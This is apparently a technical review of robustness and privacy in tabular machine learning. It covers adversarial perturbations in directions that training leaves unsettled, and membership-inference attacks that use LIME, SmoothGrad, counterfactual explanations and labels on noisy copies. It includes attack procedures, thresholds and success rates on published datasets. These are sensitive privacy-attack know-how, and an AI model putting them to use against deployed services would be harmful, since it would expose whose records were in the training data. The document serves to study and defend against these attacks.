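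On a table of hand gestures, TabPFN v2's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes in familiar groups, 0.51 for the same classes in new groups, and 0.76 for the class missing from training. Rejecting low-confidence rows would therefore have discarded known classes in new groups before the missing class.

Whether confidence rose or fell with distance also varied between tables. On a table of fetal heart recordings it fell, and more steeply for TabPFN than for trees or an ordinary neural network. On three other tables it rose, contrary to the simplified model. Confidence was a worse detector on new groups than on familiar ones for every type of model compared. The drop was 8.5 to 9.2 points for three foundation models, 5.1 for the boosted-tree model CatBoost and 2.1 for the neural network TabM.

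The experiment used unfamiliar but real rows. It did not include altered rows, which can break rules that every real row obeys. It does show that, even for real rows, a probability from one of these models is not a dependable measure of how unusual the row is. A service that wants to screen out strange queries has more reason to use distances between rows, although these become more alike in wide tables with many independent columns.

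### Directions that training leaves unsettled

The fixed difference between weights in the two-column example has a counterpart in larger networks. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) consider data that lie exactly on a flat surface in d-dimensional space, with ℓ directions perpendicular to it. Gradient descent adjusts the first layer's weights by adding multiples of training rows. These rows have no component in the ℓ perpendicular directions, so the weights keep their random initial values there.

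Those leftover weights still affect predictions on altered rows. Melamed and colleagues prove that the slope of the network's score in the unused directions is, with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16), no smaller than

√(kℓ / 2md),

where m is the number of hidden units and k the number active for the row in question. For a table with 600 columns, 20 directions of real variation and half the units active, the bound is 0.49. If the slope stayed constant, a row with a score of 2 would change class after a move of about 4, whereas two real rows of 600 standardised columns are typically about 35 apart.

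A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that the class will change, because the slope may flatten out. Melamed and colleagues prove in a second theorem that a small change can flip the class, but the theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With ℓ = 580 unused directions out of d = 600, only networks with m ≤ 3 hidden units qualify. The theorem therefore explains the mechanism better than it predicts what happens in a network of practical size. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large ones, makes the network less sensitive in the unused directions.

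Removing unused directions by reducing the number of dimensions with principal component analysis has not made models robust, which suggests that these directions are not the whole explanation. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation involving directions in which real data vary slightly. They also call these directions off-manifold, a looser use of the term.

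Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the directions of highest variance, which makes learning slow in the other directions. An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), proves that, for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks on an idealised data distribution, the number of steps needed in a low-variance direction grows with the ratio of the high variance to the low one. For the two debts with a correlation of 0.95, the difference would need roughly 39 times as many steps as the sum. As the low variance approaches zero, the time needed becomes infinite, which is the case Melamed and colleagues study.

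Slow learning matters only if the classes overlap in the high-variance directions. Haldar and colleagues give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so a perfect classifier must also check for a beak. A half-trained model can classify nearly all the data correctly from wing length while its weight on the beak is far from its final value. The decision boundary then passes closer to the data than it would after full training.

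Haldar and colleagues tested the idea on images by training networks on handwritten digits for up to 1,000 passes through the data, although the training loss was close to zero after about ten. Resistance to adversarial changes kept improving, and it improved faster with an optimiser that adapts its step size to the curvature in each direction. The network trained with that optimiser classified about 80% of attacked digits correctly when each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Haldar and colleagues cite a figure of 3.5% from earlier work with ordinary training. Longer training did not improve resistance in networks with batch normalization, a common component that rescales values between layers.

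The 80% figure may be too favourable. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, which can become too small to follow if training continues long after the loss reaches zero. A network trained this way may withstand this attack but be less robust to others. Neither version includes experiments on tabular data.

### Easier to fool, harder to fool realistically

An attacker who can submit any row can exploit directions in which the training data doesn't vary, because training didn't determine the model's weights there. But if the row has to pass as real, an evasion attacker can't move in those directions and must change the predicted class using the few that remain.

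Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured the cost of such a restriction. They confined attacks on image classifiers to a subspace V of the input space X and found that the success rate depends on, and increases with, a single quantity:

ε (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, and p > 1 sets how length is measured. For Euclidean distance, p and q are both 2, and an attack confined to 20 of 600 dimensions needs a budget √30, or about 5.5, times as large. If the limit applies to each column separately, q is 1, and an attack that can change only 20 randomly chosen columns needs a budget 30 times as large.

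The formula follows from a linear classifier. The shortest change within V that reaches the decision boundary has length |w·x + b| / ‖w_V‖_q, where w_V is the part of the weight vector w that lies in V. If V is random, the q-th powers of the weights in w_V add up, on average, to a fraction dim V / dim X of the total for w, and taking the q-th root gives the formula. The rule also held closely for three deep networks trained on digits, small photographs and large photographs, even though deep networks are not linear. On the large photographs, success dropped substantially only when the attacker was limited to less than about 10% of the dimensions, and 20 out of 600 is 3.3%.

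Godfrey and colleagues chose their subspaces at random, but real rows vary in particular directions, which are the ones the model learned from. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) shows that an attack's success depends on how well its subspace lines up with the model's gradient, the direction in which the model's score changes fastest. A random subspace of k out of d dimensions captures about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, which agrees with the 5.5. An attack confined to a subspace at right angles to the gradient can fail at any budget, while one whose subspace contains the whole gradient of a linear model needs no more budget than an unrestricted attack.

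The two-column example illustrates much of this range. Suppose the class changes at a score of 1 and the attacker starts from (0.9, 0.9). A realistic attack has to keep the columns equal, so it must go to (1, 1), a distance of 0.141, whichever function the model has learned. If any change is allowed, the shortest successful one is 0.141 for (x₁ + x₂)/2, 0.1 for x₁ and 0.016 for 5x₁ − 4x₂. Requiring realism therefore makes no difference against the first function, but makes the shortest successful attack nine times as long against the last. A penalty on large weights, which makes the model more likely to learn the first function than the last, closes this gap entirely by removing the unrealistic shortcut, but leaves the realistic attack as easy as before.

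## Membership inference from LIME and SmoothGrad explanations: an attack that failed

To explain a prediction, a service may alter copies of the customer's row, run its own model on them and return a summary of the results. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations reveal which rows are in the training set. On two wide tables, explanations based on the model's gradient did, but SmoothGrad and LIME explanations, which rely on altered copies, did not. Shokri and colleagues conjectured that the copies were too unlike real rows to reveal membership. Their experiments do not rule out other causes, and a later attack has inferred membership from LIME explanations on the same two tables.

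### How the three explanations work

Let c(x) be the probability that the model gives to the predicted class of row x. A gradient explanation is the list of slopes

φᵢ(x) = ∂c/∂xᵢ,

one for each column i. Each slope is the rate at which the probability changes as that column changes. The owner of a neural network can compute all the slopes at x itself, without altering the row.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the row k times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results:

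φ(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ ∇c(x + εⱼ).

Each εⱼ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every column.

LIME needs no gradients. The simple model that it fits to the answers on altered copies z₁, …, z_N is usually a linear function g(z) = e·z + b that minimises

Σⱼ π(zⱼ) (c(zⱼ) − g(zⱼ))² + Ω(g).

The weight π is larger for copies closer to x, and Ω usually penalizes large coefficients. The coefficients in e are the explanation.

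### The attack

Shokri and colleagues reduced each explanation to one number, the spread of its entries:

Var(φ) = Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄)², where φ̄ is the average entry.

If the spread is at most some threshold τ, the attacker concludes that the row was in the training set.

Logistic regression shows why this can work. Its gradient is p(1 − p)w, where p is the probability and w the list of weights. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 when p = 0.99 and 0.21 when p = 0.70, so the less confident prediction has a gradient 21 times as large and a spread about 450 times as large. An overfitted model is usually more confident about its training rows than about other rows, so a small gradient suggests membership. The same applies to the tanh networks that Shokri and colleagues attacked on the tables, because their output is steep near the decision boundary and flat far from it. The sum of the gradient's absolute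 values worked as well as the spread.

The attacker still has to choose the threshold τ. One version of the attack used the best possible threshold. Finding it requires knowing which rows are members, so this version measures the worst case for privacy. A practical version took the threshold from one or three shadow models. In every test, half the rows were members, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

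### The datasets

Purchase describes the shopping habits of 197,324 customers in 600 columns of zeros and ones, and the model assigns each customer to one of 100 groups. Texas, called Texas-100 above, has 67,330 rows of hospital records, also in zeros and ones, and the model predicts which of the 100 most common procedures a patient underwent. The other two tables have two classes each. For Adult, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and for Hospital, whether a diabetic patient will return within 30 days. Shokri and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour pictures with 10 and 100 classes.

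They drew four samples from each dataset and split each sample in half, training a model on one half and keeping the other half as non-members. They attacked each of the four models, using the other three as shadow models when there was enough data. Repeating this 25 times gave 100 attacks per dataset. Each Purchase and Texas model was trained on 10,000 rows.

The table below gives the average accuracy of the models and the accuracy of the gap attack, a standard baseline that guesses "member" whenever the model classifies a row correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the gap attack's accuracy is ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2. Unlike the explanation attack, it requires the row's true class.

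| Dataset | Columns | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap attack (calculated) | Did the gradient attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 600 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 62.5% | Yes |
| Texas | 6,170 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 73% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 84% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 70% | No |
| Hospital | 127 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 51.5% | No |
| Adult | 104 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50% | No |

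### What leaked and what did not

On Adult and Hospital, no attack did better than guessing, not even one that used the model's loss on each row. Those models behave almost the same on training rows as on other rows, which leaves little for any attack to detect. The image models overfit heavily, but the spread of the gradient varied so much from image to image that it hid the effect of membership.

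On Purchase and Texas, the gradient attack worked, and thresholds from three shadow models did nearly as well as the best possible ones. Other explanations that work backwards through the network gave similar results. Shokri and colleagues improved the attack only slightly by training a neural network to recognise members from the entire gradient instead of its spread. Combining the gradient with the model's probabilities and its loss did no better than the strongest of the three alone. The logistic example would suggest this, since the size of its gradient mostly repeats information already in the model's confidence.

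With SmoothGrad explanations, neither the threshold nor the neural network beat guessing. LIME took a few seconds per row, so Shokri and colleagues tested it on a smaller scale and only on Purchase and Texas. They trained each model on 1,000 rows, attacked 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and repeated this 20 times. They tried only the threshold on the spread, and even at its best value it did no better than guessing.

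Shokri and colleagues then reran the other attacks at this smaller scale. On Purchase, the plain gradient attack also failed, so LIME's failure on that dataset is not evidence that altered copies are to blame. On Texas, the gradient attack did better than in the main experiment and beat the attack on the model's probabilities, which they could not explain. The evidence against LIME therefore comes only from Texas, a table with 6,170 columns, using models trained on 1,000 rows. The evidence on SmoothGrad is stronger because it includes the main experiment.

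### Wider tables helped the gradient attack

Shokri and colleagues also generated artificial datasets with 1 to 10,000 columns and either 2 or 100 classes. The rows of each class formed a Gaussian cloud around one corner of a hypercube. For each dataset, they trained a small network on 10,000 rows and measured the correlation between gradient size and membership.

There was almost no correlation up to about 100 columns. The correlation was clear between about 1,000 and 10,000 columns but weakened toward the upper end. With two classes, the model's test accuracy began to fall at about 100 columns and its training accuracy at about 1,000. With 100 classes, test accuracy was always low, and training accuracy was high only between 1,000 and 10,000 columns. Larger and smaller networks showed the same pattern over different ranges of column counts.

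Width seems to matter here because it makes overfitting easier. For the same number of rows, a wider table is sparser, and the network can fit its training rows without learning much that applies to other rows. High dimensionality therefore helped the attacker when the explanation did not involve altered rows.

### The off-manifold conjecture

Shokri and colleagues argue that SmoothGrad and LIME query the model at points unlike its training data, where its behaviour is "completely unspecified". The model's outputs at such points would not depend on whether the original row was in the training set, so an explanation built from them could not reveal membership. They consider this a flaw in the explanations, because their models had in effect memorised the classes of many training rows and an accurate explanation should reflect that.

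The copies may be unrealistic, since Gaussian noise puts fractions into all 600 yes-or-no columns of a Purchase row. Shokri and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who showed that a dishonest model owner can tell LIME's queries from ordinary ones.

Answers to unrealistic queries may still reveal membership, because a network that has fitted a training row closely may also behave differently at points around it. The gradient attack is evidence of this. On Purchase, a gradient describes how the output changes when a 0 moves slightly toward 1. No customer can have such a row, yet the gradients reveal membership. SmoothGrad with very little noise is nearly the same as the gradient, so it should reveal membership too. Choquette-Choo and colleagues' label-only attack, which also queries noisy copies, succeeds on both tables. The conjecture can therefore hold only for copies far enough from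 the original. Shokri and colleagues did not measure how far that is or compare unrealistic copies with realistic ones.

### Averaging and sampling error can also hide membership

SmoothGrad could lose the signal even if every noisy copy were realistic. In a logistic regression with 600 columns whose weights are all 1 or −1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each column gives the model's score a standard deviation of 0.2 × √600, or about 4.9. The two rows with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70 have scores of 4.6 and 0.85, so the noise is larger than the difference between them. Without noise, the gradient for the less confident row is 21 times as large as the gradient for the other. Averaging over the noise reduces that ratio to about 1.5.

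An exact average would still rank the two rows correctly, but ordinary differences between rows could easily hide a factor of 1.5. This calculation depends on the number of columns, because the noise in the score grows with √d when the weights stay the same size, but not on whether the copies resemble real rows. An experiment that only increased the noise could not separate this effect from the conjecture, since the signal would fade under either explanation.

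LIME must also estimate one coefficient per column from a limited number of copies. The account of the LIME experiment does not give that number, but the LIME software's default for tables is 5,000. Suppose LIME fits 600 coefficients to 5,000 copies by ordinary least squares, with independent standardised columns, and the linear function explains 10% of the variance in the model's answers. The squares of the true coefficients then add up to 0.10 in units of that variance, and the squared estimation errors add up to about 0.9 × 600/(5,000 − 600), or 0.12. More than half of the measured spread in the coefficients would be sampling error. LIME's weights and its penalty on large coefficients would change these figures, but the problem would remain.

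For Texas, LIME fits 6,170 coefficients to 5,000 perturbed copies, so infinitely many linear functions match the model's outputs equally well, and the regularisation penalty determines which one LIME returns. Texas is also the only setting where LIME's failure is informative, and its explanations there may have been mostly an artefact of the fitting procedure.

A direct test would replace the independent noise with realistic copies at the same distance from the original, while keeping the model, rows, number of copies and attack the same. The membership signal should return if the conjecture is right and stay lost if averaging removed it. Drawing many more copies would test the third possibility, sampling error. The artificial datasets would also have been suitable, because their Gaussian clouds extend in every direction, so a row with a little added noise is still one that the same source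 could have produced. If SmoothGrad had lost the signal there too, unrealistic copies could not have been the reason. But Shokri and colleagues report results only for the plain gradient on those datasets, and none of the later experiments discussed below changes only the realism of the copies.

### LIME leaks on the same tables

Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, used more of what LIME returns. They treated its linear function as a local copy of the model and calculated the row's distance from the place where that function equals 0.5:

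d = |e·x + b − 0.5| / ‖e‖,

with x scaled as LIME scales it. The attacker needs one explanation per row, plus a small set of rows whose membership is already known, in order to set the threshold. About 30 such rows were enough, and about 100 worked best. These rows also determine whether members have the larger or the smaller distances, which varied between datasets. Shokri and colleagues' threshold assumed a direction in advance.

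The attack was right for 85% of rows on Purchase, 71% on Location (which has 446 columns) and 64% on Texas. On Adult, the distances of members and non-members were practically inseparable. The same was true on Purchase when the model generalised better, so this attack also depends on overfitting.

These results contradict the conjecture as a general claim. LIME's linear function comes almost entirely from the model's outputs on altered rows, yet it still revealed membership on tables with 600 and 6,170 columns. The intercept b may explain why this attack succeeded where the earlier one failed. The expression e·x + b is LIME's estimate of the model's probability at x, so the attacker partly recovers the confidence score that the service withholds. The spread of the coefficients leaves out b and therefore much of this information. However, Hamdache and colleagues used layers of 128 units, while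 the main experiment in 2019 used much larger networks, so the intercept may not account for the whole difference.

The conjecture could still be true in a weaker form, in which unrealistic copies reduce the signal without removing it. That could explain the lower accuracy on Texas, but so could sampling error in a larger number of coefficients.

### Distances to counterfactual rows

Some services explain a decision with a counterfactual, an altered row that the model puts in a different class. For a refused applicant, this might be the same row with a slightly higher income. The distance between the two rows is another estimate of how far the original row is from the decision boundary.

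Hamdache and colleagues compared three methods that create counterfactuals for tabular data. NICE starts from a nearby real row of another class and replaces some of its values. Growing Spheres samples random points at increasing distances from the original until the class changes. Wachter's method uses optimisation to search for a close row with a different class. The table gives the share of rows for which the attack was right.

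| Dataset | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 84.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Location | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Texas | 62.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% |
| Adult | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.2% |

Growing Spheres leaked more than NICE on all three tables where any method leaked, and the difference was largest on Texas, the widest. If unrealistic rows hid membership, it should have leaked less. This suggests that they don't, but the methods differ in more than realism. The distance to a NICE counterfactual depends on which real rows are available, and in a table with thousands of columns even the nearest may be far away. Hamdache and colleagues suggest this as a reason for NICE's weak result on Texas. Growing Spheres measures distance outward from the original row, which is closer to what the attacker wants to know.

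Growing Spheres also fails more often for members. On Texas, it found a counterfactual for 78.4% of members and 95.9% of non-members. This would be expected if members lie farther from the decision boundary and the search stops at some distance. An attacker could use the failures as evidence of membership.

Counterfactual distances do not reliably reveal membership on every table. Oksuz and colleagues, who reviewed nine studies of membership inference from explanations, describe the results of an earlier attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues as very uneven. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, reached 0.679 on HELOC, a table of applications for home-equity credit. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the attack identified 5.13% of members. In several configurations on Adult and on a diabetes table,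 it performed close to chance. In a study by Ezzeddine and colleagues, adding counterfactuals to an attack on a table of brain recordings raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

### Altered images carry a signal too

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) reran an attack of the 2019 type on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on members and on non-members, was 0.74 with both SmoothGrad and LIME. It was 0.71 with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input and adds no noise. On CIFAR-10, all three were close to 0.6. On a set of traffic signs, LIME reached 0.61, but SmoothGrad reached only 0.50, no better than guessing. The attacks rarely identified members with confidence. At a threshold that misclassified 0.1% of non-members as members, they identified between 0.1% and 0.4% of members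 from SmoothGrad or LIME.

Ben Hmida and colleagues' own attack identified about 10% of members on CIFAR-10 at the same threshold, using either SmoothGrad or LIME explanations. They trained it with non-members from a different data source than the members, so it may partly have learned to distinguish the sources. When both came from the same source, the attack identified 0.07% of members with SmoothGrad and 0.37% with LIME.

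Other attacks on images use the explanation to decide what to alter. Liu and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, rank the parts of a picture by importance. They then mask the most or least important parts step by step and record how the model's confidence changes. In one representative setting on CIFAR-100, the attack's AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931 for seven explanation methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad. A version that masked parts of the picture without using an explanation also did much better than older attacks, so a good part of the signal came from the altered pictures.

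Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, measured how this signal changes with the amount of masking. They replaced the most important pixels of CIFAR-100 images with the image's average intensity and measured the change in the model's probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With 10% of the pixels masked, the average divergence was 2.6 for members and 2.2 for non-members. The separation was clearest at 20%, with averages of 4.6 and 3.8. At 50%, the averages were 8.0 and 7.7, so the two groups were nearly the same.

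Members' predictions changed more than non-members', although the 2019 attack assumed that they would be more stable. This may be because members' predictions started out more confident and so had more confidence to lose. The weaker form of the conjecture predicts the convergence at heavy masking, but masking half of a picture's most important pixels also removes much of what the picture shows, so the model may have had too little left to recognise in either group.

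## Membership inference from labels on noisy copies: an attack that worked

An attacker can also query a model about altered copies of a row without asking for an explanation. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did this using only the predicted classes. Their attack correctly judged whether a row was in the training data for 87.4% of rows on Purchase and 80.3% on Texas, the two tables on which Shokri and colleagues learned nothing from SmoothGrad and LIME explanations.

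### How the attack works

The attacker submits many noisy copies of a record whose true class they know. If the model gives the true class to a large enough share of the copies, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training set.

The attacker uses a shadow model to choose the noise level and the required share. Choquette-Choo and colleagues assume that the attacker has data from the same source as the training set and knows what type of network the owner used and how the owner trained it.

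Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found that training images tend to lie farther from the decision boundary than other images, and based a similar attack on this difference.

### Results on four tables

Choquette-Choo and colleagues attacked small neural networks trained on 1,600 rows for Location and 10,000 for each of the other tables. They used 10,000 queries per record, and half the records were members.

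They compared the noise attack with the gap attack, which needs only one query, and with a confidence attack, which uses the model's full list of class probabilities.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Confidence attack | Noise attack | Noise attack minus gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% | 6.4 points |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 20.3 points |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 17.1 points |
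| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% | 0 points |

The noise attack came within four points of the confidence attack on every table and beat it on Purchase. The noisy copies' contribution is the noise attack's margin over the gap attack, which uses no copies. On Texas, the noise attack was 30.3 points better than guessing and the gap attack was 23.9 points better, so the copies added 6.4 points there. They added nothing on Adult.

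Hiding or distorting a model's probabilities does not stop the noise attack. MemGuard, a defence that changes the probabilities but never the predicted class, reduced the confidence attack's accuracy to 50% on all four tables but did not change the noise attack's accuracy.

### Why unrealistic copies can still reveal membership

Suppose a linear classifier assigns a row to a class and the row is at distance m from the decision boundary. The attacker adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every column. The noise has the same standard deviation, s, in every direction, including the one that leads straight to the boundary. The class changes only if the noise moves the row more than m in that direction, so

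P(the label survives) = Φ(m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The number of columns does not appear in the formula. The label survives 97.7% of the time if m = 2s and 84.1% if m = s. With 10,000 copies of each row, about 9,770 labels would survive for the first row and 8,410 for the second. Even 100 copies would usually be enough to tell these two rows apart.

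In a table with 600 columns, a noisy copy is typically 24.5s from the original, about 12 times the distance to the boundary when m = 2s. The label is still unchanged 97.7% of the time because nearly all of this movement is parallel to the boundary. Parallel movement may produce an applicant whose debts do not add up, but it does not affect the predicted class.

The result is different if the attacker fixes the total length of the noise, for instance to keep the copies close to the original. In a table with d columns, noise of length L in a random direction typically moves a copy L/√d toward or away from the boundary, or about 0.04L for 600 columns and 0.013L for 6,170. If L is twice the distance to the boundary, about one label in eight changes in a table with six columns, but practically none do in a table with 600. To keep the label count just as informative in wider tables, the attacker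 has to lengthen the noise in proportion to √d, which a constant amount of noise per column does. The copies then move farther from the original as the table gets wider.

The noise scale still has to suit the rows' distances from the boundary. If two rows are 4s and 5s away, even 10,000 copies of each will probably produce no changed labels, and the rows will look equally stable. If they are 0.1s and 0.2s away, their labels will stay the same on about 54% and 58% of copies, a difference that ordinary variation between rows can easily hide.

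### When the model is sensitive in unrealistic directions

The linear formula also shows why the attack can still work when the training data do not determine the weights. In the earlier example with two identical columns, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 5x₁ − 4x₂ fit the training data equally well. If the class changes at a score of 1, the rows (0.8, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.9) are 0.283 and 0.141 from the first function's boundary, and 0.031 and 0.016 from the second's. The second function is much more sensitive to noise, but under both functions (0.8, 0.8) is twice as far from the boundary as (0.9, 0.9). The attacker would therefore get the same ranking from either function after adjusting the amount of noise.

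That adjustment may be difficult because the shadow model may have different weights from the target. Noise that works well on a shadow model resembling the first function would be about nine times too strong for a target resembling the second. In a nonlinear network, the sensitivity can also differ from row to row, which would make the ranking less reliable.

Flipping 0/1 columns can also bias the score toward one class. Suppose a linear classifier has 600 weights, each 1 or −1, and the attacker flips each column with probability 0.05. The flips add noise to the score with a standard deviation of 5.3. If they don't also shift the average score, labels stay the same about as often as the formula predicts. But in a sparse table, most flips turn a 0 into a 1. If the columns that are usually 0 have weights averaging 0.1 in favour of one class, 30 flips shift the average score by about 3 toward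 that class. Rows of that class then look more stable and rows of the other class less stable, whether or not they were in the training set. Setting a separate threshold for each class removes part of this bias.

### A second test on Purchase and Texas

Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, also ran the noise attack on these two tables. They queried hundreds of copies per record instead of 10,000, and flipped 1 to 30 columns on Purchase and 1 to 100 on Texas. Flipping more columns made the attack less accurate, because the model then misclassified too many copies of members as well.

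The table below shows results for undefended networks. The last Texas network uses ReLU units and the other two networks use tanh.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap attack (calculated) | Noise attack | Best attack using one query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, tanh | 99.98% | 83.2% | 58.4% | 65.8% | 67.3% |
| Texas, tanh | 79.3% | 52.3% | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| Texas, ReLU | 98.8% | 47.0% | 75.9% | 80.7% | 81.7% |

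The noise attack beat the gap attack each time, but only by 1.2 points on the first Texas network. Even these figures slightly favour the attacker, since Tang and colleagues report the accuracy for the number of flips that worked best. The attack was much more accurate on the ReLU network, which was also much more overfitted.

One of their defences gives more direct evidence that altered copies carry information about membership. It trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data. When a query matches a training row, the defence averages the answers of 10 networks that were not trained on that row. Attackers who used the resulting probabilities for the original rows were right 50.3% of the time on Purchase and 50.7% on Texas, about the same as guessing.

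Tang and colleagues then flipped one randomly chosen column in each row. The altered row no longer matched anything in the training set, so the defence could use networks that had trained on the original. Attack accuracy rose to 60.8% on Purchase and 64.1% on Texas. Training on a row also helped the networks classify copies with one changed value. On Purchase, the defended model classified 99.1% of altered training rows correctly, compared with 83.0% of altered rows from outside the training set.

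### Why this attack worked where SmoothGrad and LIME failed

The noise attack has to estimate only one number per record, the share of noisy copies that keep their label. With 5,000 copies, the standard error of that share is at most 0.7 percentage points, whether the table has six columns or 6,170. LIME needs a coefficient for every column, and its explanation has to attribute the model's behaviour to the right ones. The attack doesn't need this attribution. Two models that rely on entirely different columns give the same label count if the row is equally far from both decision boundaries.

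The attacker can also choose how much noise to add. In the previous section's logistic regression with 600 columns, two rows had probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70. With noise of 0.2 per column, their labels would stay the same about 83% and 57% of the time. With noise of 0.05, they would stay the same 99.99% and 76% of the time. Too much noise weakens both the label count and SmoothGrad, but an attacker who receives a SmoothGrad explanation cannot change the noise used to produce it.

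Some of the advantage comes from knowing the true class, which Shokri and colleagues' explanation attack did not use. A fair comparison should therefore attribute only the improvement over the gap attack to the noisy copies. That improvement was large on Purchase and modest on Texas.

The realism of the noisy copies may also account for part of the difference. A purchase record with a few random flips could belong to an unusual customer, but SmoothGrad's copies could not, because they contain fractions. Neither study ran both attacks on the same models, so the contribution of each factor is unknown.

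### Overfitting and query costs

Choquette-Choo and colleagues' models overfitted. The gap attack's accuracy implies that training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 48 percentage points on Texas, 44 on Location, 34 on Purchase and 17 on Adult. The researchers deliberately used the same small training sets as earlier studies, to test whether an attacker can learn as much from labels as from probabilities where attacks already succeed. On images, they found that all the attacks weakened as the training set grew.

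In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) consider an attack a realistic threat only if it works on models where this difference is at most 10 points. None of the four models meets that condition. Neither do Tang and colleagues' undefended networks, although the Purchase network comes closer, with a difference of about 17 points.

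The number of queries is a smaller obstacle. Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite a commercial price of about $0.10 per 1,000 queries, so testing one record with 10,000 queries would cost about a dollar. But testing a thousand records would take ten million queries, which a service might notice. Jebreel and colleagues consider more than 500 queries per record high. Choquette-Choo and colleagues say an attacker can get around query limits by using several accounts.

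The noise attack may work with fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, it did better than Choquette-Choo and colleagues' other label-only attacks with under 300 queries per image. With more queries, an attack that searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary did better. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did not report how the number of queries affected accuracy on the tabular datasets.

### High accuracy can still mean many false alarms

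An attacker cannot judge from average accuracy alone how far to trust a positive result. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks found nearly all members, so most errors were false alarms. If half the candidates were members and the noise attack on Purchase found all of them, its 87.4% accuracy would mean that it also flagged about 25% of non-members. About 80% of the flagged records would then be members.

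Members are often much rarer. Jebreel and colleagues calculate precision, the share of flagged records that really are members, as

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR),

where p is the share of members among the candidates, TPR the share of members flagged and FPR the share of non-members flagged. If p is 10%, the precision of the Purchase attack falls to about 31%. Jebreel and colleagues require 95%, which an attack that finds every member could reach only by flagging fewer than 0.6% of non-members.

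Choquette-Choo and colleagues defend the even split with the example of someone who took part in one of two medical studies. An attacker who knows this, but not which study, would start from a probability of 50%. An attacker would not have such information about most targets.

A stricter threshold did not solve the problem in a test on images. In *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) measured the highest precision that each label-only attack could reach on CIFAR-10 while still finding more than 1% of members. The Gaussian-noise attack reached only 61.3%, using about 700 queries per image. Peng and colleagues attribute this to using one threshold for all images. Members are more stable on average, but some images are easy to classify and would be stable whether or not the model had trained on them.

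Peng and colleagues' own attack adjusts the perturbation to each image. It adds just enough for stand-in models that never trained on the image to misclassify it, then submits the perturbed image to the target model once. If the target still gives the correct class, it probably trained on that image. The attack reached 96.2% precision, but they tested it only on images.

### Tabular foundation models

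In the most recent tabular test, the noise attack did little better than guessing. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) tried to infer whether a record was in TabPFN's context, the labelled table the model uses to make predictions. They tested the attack on five small tables, none with many columns.

This version compared each record with itself, unlike the 2021 attack. Wahdany and colleagues built 128 contexts, half with the record and half without it, and measured how often noise changed the predicted class in each half. They then checked which half the target model's behaviour resembled more. This should avoid mistaking easy records for members.

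The attack's average AUC was still only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. When set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, it found 1.4% of members. LiRA, an attack that makes the same comparison using the model's probability for the true class, had an AUC of 0.73 and found 9.9% of members at the same false positive rate. On the Vehicle table, LiRA's AUC was 0.98 and the noise attack's was 0.64, so the labels of noisy copies missed much of the information about membership in the model's probabilities.

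Tuning made little difference. On a table of German credit applicants, Wahdany and colleagues varied the number of copies from 10 to 100 and the noise from 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations per column, and the AUC stayed between 0.52 and 0.55. It was highest with the most noise, so adding more might have helped slightly.

One possible reason is that a single context row has little influence on the decision boundary. If TabPFN works much like a weighted vote, adding a record to the context might raise the probability of its class from 0.90 to 0.93. LiRA can detect such a change, but few noisy copies would get a different label because of it. A network that has memorised its training rows may instead move its boundary well away from them.

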